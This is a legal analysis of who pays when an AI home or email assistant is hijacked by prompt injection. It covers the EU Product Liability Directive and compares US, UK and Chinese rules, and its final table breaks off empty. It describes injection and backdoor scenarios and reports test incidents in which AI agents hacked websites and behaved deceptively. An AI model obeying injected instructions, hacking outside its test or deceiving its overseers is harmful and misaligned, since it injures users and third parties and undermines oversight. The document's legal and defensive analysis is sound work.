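In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the manufacturer was careless. Since 1985, EU law has also made manufacturers liable without fault, so the victim needs to prove only damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The PLD settles this by treating software as a product whether people install it, access it through the cloud or pay for it as a service. It therefore covers chatbots that people use only in a browser, which the CRA probably doesn't cover. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own brand. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier isn't acting commercially.

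However, information is not a product. If a hijacked assistant gives dangerous advice, its manufacturer might therefore argue that the advice caused the harm, while the victim would blame the software that produced it. The manufacturer's argument is much weaker when the assistant acts by itself, for instance by opening a door.

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in an earlier version of the text). Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update may bring an older product under the new rules, but the directive's text suggests that a routine update won't. An update that lets an AI assistant released in 2025 unlock doors for the first time probably would, because it creates a new danger.

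The PLD doesn't apply directly, so each of the 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

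Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government still hadn't sent parliament a bill by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, victims may have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

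### One hijacked assistant, four losses

Suppose Eva, who lives in Germany, buys a new model of home assistant in January 2027. It consists of a speaker and an app, and it can read her calendar, open her smart lock, organise her photographs and make payments. She also lets it read her employer's mailbox. A criminal sends her a calendar invitation with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them. The damages she can recover depend on what the criminal made the assistant do.

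| What the assistant does | What the PLD covers | Where else a victim can look |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the door, and a burglar injures Eva's guest | Medical costs and lost income, plus pain and suffering if national law allows | The burglar, if the police find him |
| Erases family photographs | The cost of recovering them | Eva's contract with the seller or storage service |
| Empties Eva's bank account | Nothing for the money itself | The bank, a contract claim, or a claim based on fault |
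| Copies her employer's emails | Nothing | The employer's contracts, a claim based on fault, or data-protection law |

#### The injured guest

The guest has the clearest case. The PLD gives a claim to any natural person (a human being, not a company) harmed by a defective product, so it doesn't matter that the guest didn't buy the assistant. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, such as an anxiety disorder that needs treatment, but not a sleepless night.

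If the burglar also takes the guest's laptop, compensation is less certain. The PLD covers "damage to, or destruction of" property, and a stolen laptop may be intact. A smashed laptop is easier to claim for, unless the guest used it only for work. There is no minimum claim, and countries can't cap the total. Januschewsky notes that victims previously had to bear the first €500 of property damage.

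#### The lost photographs

The PLD now covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of restoring it. Eva cannot claim restoration costs if she can restore the photographs from a backup for free. If they are permanently lost, her financial loss may be small even though they meant a great deal to her. Under the PLD, national law governs compensation for such non-material losses. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), the German draft applied general civil-law principles to these losses.

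Eva could also lose her claim if she used the photographs for work. The PLD covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if they are also used privately. If Eva sells some of her pictures, the manufacturer will probably argue that the PLD excludes those files.

#### The empty bank account

The PLD doesn't compensate purely financial losses, meaning those that don't result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Eva might try to recover the money from her bank as an unauthorised payment, but the bank could reply that she had given the assistant access herself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. This suggests the argument Eva would face, although an American bank's warning doesn't determine what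 a European bank owes.

If the theft caused Eva medically recognised depression, she might recover the cost of treating it but not the stolen money. She would also have to prove that the defect led to the depression.

#### The copied emails

Her employer can't claim under the PLD, because it is a company and the emails are professional data. Even a private person couldn't claim if someone had only copied her emails, because the directive distinguishes a data leak from the destruction of data.

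People whose personal details were in the emails may have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which the PLD leaves intact. They might claim against the employer for failing to protect their data, and the employer would then have to rely on its contracts to recover the cost from the assistant's supplier.

Attacks like EchoLeak and SearchLeak copy data without destroying it, so their victims would get no compensation under the PLD for the leak itself. The directive is better suited to products like talking dolls and door locks than to AI office assistants.

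### When is an assistant defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect or that is required" by EU or national law. The first part of the test depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it doesn't matter whether Eva is unusually trusting or suspicious. A court considers all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product, which other devices it will work with, whether it learns after the sale, and which cybersecurity requirements are relevant to its safety.

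These factors help the guest. A calendar obviously receives invitations from strangers, and the manufacturer designed the assistant to work with a lock. A warning in the manual about hidden instructions wouldn't make an otherwise defective assistant safe. The manufacturer can't excuse the assistant's behaviour as unpredictable either, since under the directive's recitals, whoever designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

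The manufacturer's best argument is that no assistant resists every prompt injection, so the public can't expect one to. Under the PLD, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists or because its manufacturer later improves it.

This defence is reasonable for the model but weak for the whole assistant. The manufacturer could have made the lock require a code for every request to open the door, whatever the model had read, and could have kept deleted photographs for 30 days. A court could accept that nobody knows how to build a model that resists every injection and still decide that a stranger's calendar invitation shouldn't be able to open a front door.

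Courts haven't yet applied the new test to such a product. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software fault justifies compensation.

#### When breaking a safety rule helps the victim

The court must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. The manufacturer can still try to prove that the product was safe enough.

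Freshfields argues that this makes the AI Act and the CRA the practical standard for defects. It thinks breaches of rules about the product itself, such as the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI, should trigger the presumption. It doubts that breaches of rules about the manufacturer's procedures should, because a company can keep poor records and still sell a safe product. But the same analysis later gives failure to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption, so even specialist lawyers seem unsure which breaches count.

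Timing limits how much this helps Eva's guest. The CRA's security duties mostly start in December 2027, and an ordinary home assistant is usually not high-risk under the AI Act. For an assistant sold in January 2027, the guest would probably have to rely on the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires products to be safe but is much less specific. A buyer in 2028 will be able to cite more specific requirements. For example, if the CRA requires an assistant to keep a log and it has none, a court could presume a defect for that reason alone.

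### Proving what happened inside the machine

Eva's guest knows that the door opened at night and a burglar came in, but the manufacturer has the logs, the test results and any earlier complaints. Once the guest has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate.

Freshfields suggests that, for an AI product, the evidence disclosed could include source code, training data and test reports. The guest would probably learn more from records of injection tests involving the lock, and from messages in which engineers discussed adding a code. The manufacturer may have to compile existing information into a new document, and a court can require it to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The manufacturer can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential, and can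 also request evidence from the guest.

If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what it should, the court must presume that the product was defective. In some countries, this presumption may be the manufacturer's main incentive to disclose. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft law excludes fines and bailiffs as ways to enforce disclosure, and that Denmark's expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents.

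The PLD contains three other presumptions that might help:

- A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The guest could say that a door opening for a burglar is just as obvious, but the manufacturer might answer that the lock worked perfectly and carried out a command.
- Once the victim has proved a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect. Courts will judge this mainly from similar cases, and there are few so far involving prompt injection.
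- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely.

The last presumption will probably matter most for AI. The guest would have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but wouldn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

Freshfields calls this a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, whereas the European Parliament and Council say the rule is designed to avoid one. Which description is more accurate depends on how much evidence a court needs before it calls a defect likely. If the court needs only evidence that the door opened without a request from Eva, the manufacturer will have to explain what happened. If the guest also needs an expert to reproduce the attack, much of the original difficulty remains. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording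 for "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

The German industry federation BDI thinks the balance has already shifted too far toward claimants. In an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), it warns of legal uncertainty and abusive claims, and asks for a narrow reading of the new rules and stronger protection of trade secrets. The concern about secrets is understandable, because a competitor could learn a lot from an AI company's test reports. But the company usually holds the only evidence of what its assistant did, so few victims could prove their claims without disclosure.

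### Why the criminal's part doesn't reduce the claim

Under Article 13 of the PLD, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example of such an act. The guest can therefore claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even though a criminal sent the invitation and a burglar caused the injury. The manufacturer may then try to recover money from the criminals under national law.

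A lock is meant to keep burglars out, so it would be odd to excuse the maker of one that fails because a burglar got in. Criminals are also often impossible to find or unable to pay, so if courts divided the damages according to blame, the victim might receive a small part from the manufacturer and nothing from anyone else.

Under the rule, a manufacturer is liable for a successful attack only if the victim shows that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the damage. If the assistant had required a code and the burglar had tricked Eva into revealing it, the manufacturer could argue that its product was as safe as the public may expect. It could also argue that the burglar would have broken a window anyway.

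A victim's carelessness can reduce their compensation. If the burglar injured Eva after she ignored a security update that would have prevented the attack, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation. It would have less reason to reduce the guest's, because the guest had no control over Eva's updates. The manufacturer isn't responsible for an update that the owner failed to install, but the guest could still base a claim on a defect that existed when the assistant was sold.

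### Who receives the claim?

The manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including parts that other companies supplied with its consent. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the guest can also claim against the model's developer, and can demand the full amount from either company. The developer may argue that the model was sound and the assistant's design caused the problem.

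The maker of the lock might also have to pay. Under the PLD, a digital service can count as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions. The directive's example is a voice assistant that controls other devices. This applies if the lock's maker presents the assistant as part of its product, but not if the maker only recommends certain brands or makes a connection technically possible.

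When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that give buyers the impression that they are the seller.

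None of these companies can use its terms of service to exclude its liability to the victim, though they can agree among themselves who finally bears the cost.

### When the missing update is the defect

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the sale. Under the PLD, this defence fails if the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from software or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates.

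The directive makes the manufacturer pay for harm that a missing update causes, though the requirement to supply updates comes from the CRA. Under this wording, the manufacturer may remain liable after it ends support. Suppose the assistant's maker stops supporting it in 2032, and in 2034 criminals find a new way to open the door. If the company could still send an update, it may still be responsible.

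A victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally end ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

### Could the manufacturer say that nobody knew?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. A start-up that has never heard of prompt injection is therefore held to the knowledge of the researchers who study it.

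The defence looks hopeless for prompt injection in general, because programmers have publicly discussed the attack since 2022 and its indirect form since 2023. By the time Eva buys her assistant, a manufacturer will have had years to consider what happens if a calendar invitation contains instructions.

The manufacturer might instead argue that this invitation used a trick nobody had seen before. But the test under the PLD is whether the defect was discoverable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact attack. If the defect is that text from a stranger can open the door without a separate check, anyone could have found it by looking at the design. The manufacturer would have a stronger defence if the court defined the defect narrowly, as an unknown flaw in one filter.

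The lack of a complete fix does not support the defence either, because the defence covers defects that nobody could discover, and a known problem can remain unsolved. It matters only earlier in the case, when the court decides how much safety the public may expect.

The defence would be stronger if the model had a hidden backdoor. If an attacker had poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase made the assistant open the door, ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor. The manufacturer could argue that no known method would have found the phrase. However, it would have to prove that even the best available techniques would have failed, including any that only the model's developer could use. It would still have to explain why the lock had no separate check.

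The wording also leaves some doubt about timing. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, whereas the recital mentions only the period of control. If researchers discover a new kind of attack in 2028, the manufacturer will want the court to consider what people knew in January 2027, when the product reached the market. The recital and the rule on missing updates both favour the victim.

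Countries can also restrict or exclude the defence. Finland's draft excludes it, as Finnish law already does. Germany keeps it, with an existing exception for genetic engineering. Freeman and colleagues list eight other countries that have chosen to keep it, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular industries. A manufacturer could therefore succeed with this defence in Germany but not in Finland, even for the same assistant.

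### Should the EU revive its AI liability rules?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about AI systems and to prove that someone's carelessness had caused the harm. It could have helped them recover losses the PLD doesn't cover, such as Eva's money, where national law allowed a claim. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

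The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared a harmful AI model to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

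Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which don't yet apply. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But some centre-right politicians disagree. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss among the members of parliament who see gaps in the law.

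The PLD will treat an AI product that injures someone at home much like the exploding charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't quite fit. Her point about testing is stronger, because a developer can defend itself under the PLD by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked during a test, couldn't have claimed under the directive anyway, because it is a company.

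Kokalari's reply is weak for a different reason, because the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone. Supporters of the present rules could argue more convincingly that the PLD has barely begun to apply, that national fault and contract law still covers other losses, and that Parliament should see how courts use these laws before adding another. Waiting would hurt people like Eva, who would have to prove, without the PLD's help in obtaining evidence, that a manufacturer's carelessness emptied their accounts.

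## How do the United States, the United Kingdom and China treat the same weakness?

A company that sells an email assistant only in the United States doesn't have to assess the product's security before release, because no federal statute sets general security requirements for software. The United Kingdom has a security law for connected consumer devices, but its guidance for AI is voluntary. China has binding rules for generative AI services and for software flaws, although the AI rules mainly govern what a chatbot may write.

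### The partial rules in the United States

American product-safety law developed around physical goods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a toaster that catches fire, but its statute covers "articles" that consumers use, and an app may not be one. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices, such as talking dolls that go online, to build in reasonable security features, but this requirement does not cover downloaded software.

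The maker of an email assistant therefore mainly risks lawsuits and action by consumer-protection authorities. A few states also have rules for companies that develop the largest models.

#### Unfair or deceptive security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated a failure to take reasonable security measures as such a practice, according to *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity and Privacy*, by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. State attorneys general bring similar cases under their own laws.

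A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. Advertising that an assistant keeps its owner's mail private could therefore be deceptive if any stranger can make the assistant forward that mail.

The FTC has found it harder to act on a weakness that nobody has exploited. In 2017 it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, over flaws such as passwords that customers couldn't change. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified any consumer the flaws had harmed, but let several deception claims proceed. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a security programme. A company that makes no promises about security is therefore in a stronger position than one that advertises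 it, at least until an attack succeeds. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Twelve days after sending the subpoenas, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received demands too.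 Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests, so the AI was the attacker, not the target. Still, the FTC asked for the documents it would need to compare what the companies told customers about security with what their engineers knew. A subpoena gathers evidence before a possible lawsuit and doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

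#### When a theft of weights must be reported

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

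A developer that discovers a criminal has copied the weights of its leading model has nothing to report under this part of the law if nobody has been hurt. If the copy later contributes to a death, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By then the thief may have removed the model's safeguards and passed it on, and the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved. The EU's voluntary code for the largest models is more sensible here because it calls for a report within five days of learning of the theft, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

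New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the time limit to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). California's threshold has already proved high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that officials there decided OpenAI didn't have to report the summer incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

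SB 53 does more to prevent the theft of model weights than to address it afterward. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. A developer that fails to publish or follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October 2026 that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that it didn't say how it would enforce the demand or punish a company that didn't disclose. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their AI systems break out of a test and hack somebody.

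A week after the White House statement, NIST and two other federal agencies published voluntary advice on such incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the advice separates a "control incident", in which an agent crosses its operator's limits without being told to, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its data is the target. An event caused mainly by a prompt injection isn't a control incident, so a hijacked email assistant would count as an ordinary break-in. In such cases, every US state already requires companies to tell people if thieves obtain certain kinds of personal data, but these laws usually don't cover a stolen contract or list of product ideas.

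#### Medical devices

American law treats cybersecurity as part of safety most clearly in medicine. Since 2023, manufacturers have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that an internet-connected medical device is secure before selling it. The rule also applies to software with a medical purpose. An app that calculated warfarin doses would probably need approval, and the attack on warfarin data that Kumar and colleagues described would be a reason to refuse it.

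The device manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for researchers to report them. It must also supply updates, list the device's software components, and show that its design and maintenance processes give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA can reject an application that lacks any of this. For many products, this system is stricter than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which most manufacturers assess themselves.

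The FDA also treats an unexploited weakness as a failure. In 2017 it approved a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. No patient was known to have been attacked. The patients kept their pacemakers and visited a clinic for a software update.

An email assistant has no medical purpose, so none of this applies to it, even if a doctor uses it to read messages from patients.

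### Would a safer design have prevented the harm?

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court asks how much safety the public is entitled to expect. Many American courts instead ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. Some states also use a test based on consumers' expectations, and California allows a victim to rely on either test.

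Suppose the burglary at Eva's house had happened in an American state that uses the safer-design test. A stranger's calendar invitation told her home assistant to open the door, and a burglar injured her guest. The guest would have to identify a safer design, and the obvious one is a lock that needs a code whatever the assistant has read. If the code requirement would have cost the manufacturer $2 for each of 500,000 assistants, it would have cost $1 million in total. If it would have prevented ten burglaries that cost their victims $300,000 each, it would have saved $3 million, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. Juries weigh the same costs and savings, though courts rarely have such exact figures.

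The manufacturer could defend itself more easily if the guest proposed a complete redesign, such as CaMeL, which makes the assistant fail more often at ordinary tasks. Arguing for a cheap limit on one dangerous action is therefore more promising than arguing for a better model. The guest would probably need an expert witness to make that argument, though American courts give both sides broad rights to demand each other's documents before trial.

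#### Is software a product?

The safer-design test helps only if product liability law applies, and American courts have long hesitated to apply that law to words and ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court reasoned that the law covered the physical book but not the information in it.

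In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, killed himself in February 2024. The judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge didn't decide whether the app was defective, and the case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

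A similar case began in California after a 16-year-old's death in April 2025. According to Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, his parents claim that a chatbot encouraged his self-harm and that its maker is liable for a defective design and for failing to warn users.

Nobody hacked either chatbot, but the reasoning in *Garcia* applies well to some attacks, since a missing lock code is plainly part of a product's design. It applies less well when a hijacked assistant gives dangerous advice, because the manufacturer can argue that the advice was information, like the entry on mushrooms.

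#### The criminal in the middle

The manufacturer can also argue that the criminal caused the injury. In American law, a third person's crime can break the causal link between a defect and the harm, particularly if the manufacturer had no reason to expect the crime. The argument is weak when the design was unsafe because of the risk of that very crime, as with a door lock that burglars can easily open. A manufacturer that sells an assistant in 2027 can hardly argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

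In some US states, the guest may still receive less because jurors can assign part of the fault to a wrongdoer who isn't in court. If they assign 70% to the burglar and the manufacturer pays only for its own 30%, the guest recovers $30,000 of a $100,000 loss, unless the burglar is found and can pay. The EU directive doesn't allow this reduction.

If a weakness never leads to an attack, the product's owners usually have no legal claim. In 2015 researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued, arguing that they had paid too much for cars that criminals could hack. In 2022 a US federal appeals court rejected their case because they hadn't produced evidence of any loss. Their remedy was the recall, which didn't depend on a lawsuit.

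#### Money and secrets

Most thefts through an email assistant cause no physical injury or damage, which is a bigger obstacle to a product liability claim than the criminal's involvement. American courts generally don't let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses, and expect them to rely on their contracts instead. Eva couldn't use it to recover the money from her emptied bank account, nor could her employer claim for its copied emails. Their contracts with the assistant's supplier may limit damages to a few months' fees. It is uncertain whether product liability covers erased photographs, because courts disagree about whether data is property.

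California offers a way around this for some personal data. Simon and colleagues explain that if a business fails to maintain reasonable security and a thief takes unencrypted personal information, each affected consumer can claim between $100 and $750 per incident without proving a financial loss. If a hijacked assistant leaked the names and social security numbers of 10,000 Californians, their claims would total between $1 million and $7.5 million. But the law covers only certain sensitive details, and the defendant would usually be the business that held the data, so an employer might have to pay its staff and then try to recover the money from the assistant's supplier.

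#### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to Product Law Perspective, the Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. This would settle the argument that *Garcia* left open, though it wouldn't by itself make a hijacked assistant defective. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

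Several newer proposals compete with it. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). That would help Hugging Face more than the owner of a hijacked mailbox. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The effect on victims would depend on whether the draft also overrode ordinary state claims for damages. In the House, a Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue AI developers,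 according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Who gets the machine's share of the blame?

If a case like the guest's reaches trial, jurors may have to divide the fault in percentages. They may think the AI itself is partly to blame, but it can't be a defendant or pay anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes in an experiment with 199 American adults recruited online.

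Each participant read two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned two legal rules and saw how their percentages would change the payments.

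Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed it (73%), part of the AI's share of the blame later moved to the victim, the user or both, even though the company could have taken all of it.

This is partly arithmetic. Three participants happened to give the same first answer about the manuscript, and then went different ways.

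| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One enlarged every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who enlarged every share in proportion was only redistributing the AI's 15%, and showed no bias against the victim. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the share of answers in which blame moved to the victim or user fell to 27%. This is the better measure of bias, but the victim loses money either way. If the loss is $100,000 and the law deducts the victim's own share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first division, $88,000 under the second and $75,000 under the third. In a state that denies compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault,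 the victim would receive nothing under any of them.

Learning the legal rules had little effect on the answers. Only 10 of 258 crossed a threshold at which a rule would sharply change the payment, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that hadn't learned about that threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let victims claim their full losses, minus their own share of the blame, from any careless company or user without tempting jurors to invent fault. This rule would protect a victim when the user has no money, but it wouldn't help in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim.

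The experiment has little direct bearing on intrusion, because its stories concerned unintentional harm and gave participants no intruder to blame. People might place most of the blame on a criminal, including some they would otherwise place on the company. In the story about deleted files, the AI did what a hijacked assistant might do, but without an outsider's instruction, and 37% of answers gave it some of the blame. Participants also decided alone, without the discussion real jurors have. Repeating the experiment with a hidden instruction and an unknown attacker would be easy and far more informative.

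### The United Kingdom

The UK has a binding law for devices and a voluntary code for AI, and the code addresses the weaknesses of generative AI much more directly. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network, such as speakers, cameras and toys. Manufacturers can't use a default password that is easy to guess or the same on every device. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and tell buyers how long security updates will continue. Importers and shops can't sell a product if they know it doesn't comply. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

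The Act covers the talking doll and any app its buyer needs to use it. A doll with its own password, a contact address and a published end date for updates could meet all three requirements and still obey instructions hidden in a web page. The Act sets no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer could promise a very short one. It does not cover an email assistant that people download to a laptop or use in a browser.

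The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of old models and data, and apply to companies that develop AI systems, operate them or control their data.

Some of the provisions would make an email assistant safer. A developer should give the system only the access it needs to other systems and assess the risk of that access. It should record changes to the instructions it gives the system, which would have helped in Microsoft's email experiment. It should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Developers can take these steps even if their models can still be hijacked, but the law doesn't require them to.

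ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later developed this into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can make the guidance binding by writing the standard into a contract, and can refuse an assistant that doesn't follow it. That would help a hospital or a bank more than a family buying a toy. EN 304 223 is separate from prEN 18282, the draft standard for the EU's AI Act.

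British reporting duties depend on what an attack affects. A company must generally tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours if a breach of personal data puts people at risk. Operators of essential services and some digital services must also report incidents with a significant impact, according to Simon and colleagues. Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, neither duty requires a manufacturer to report a flaw merely because criminals are exploiting it.

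The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries and some damage to private property, even if they were not at fault. It follows the EU's old rules and covers "goods", so Eva's guest could probably claim compensation over a speaker that opened the door. A chatbot in a browser may not count as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, took on a review of these rules in 2025, partly because of software and AI. Until the law changes, people harmed by software alone will usually have to prove negligence or a breach of contract.

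### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to services offered to the public since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, defines "security" for generative AI services, and much of it concerns banned content. For example, testers sample a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The standard also calls for providers to monitor for malicious input, including injection attacks, but a chatbot could pass the content tests and still leak a user's files. China's Civil Code lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving fault, but it doesn't specify whether a chatbot is a product.

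China's rules on software flaws go further than Europe's. Since September 2021, makers of network hardware and software have had to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if no attacker has exploited it. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to report EchoLeak in January 2025, months before it finished the repair. Researchers generally can't publish a flaw before a fix exists, or pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Early reports help the authorities warn other companies, but they also give the state a list of unrepaired weaknesses that it could use for its own attacks.

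### Who must act, who must report and who can sue

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
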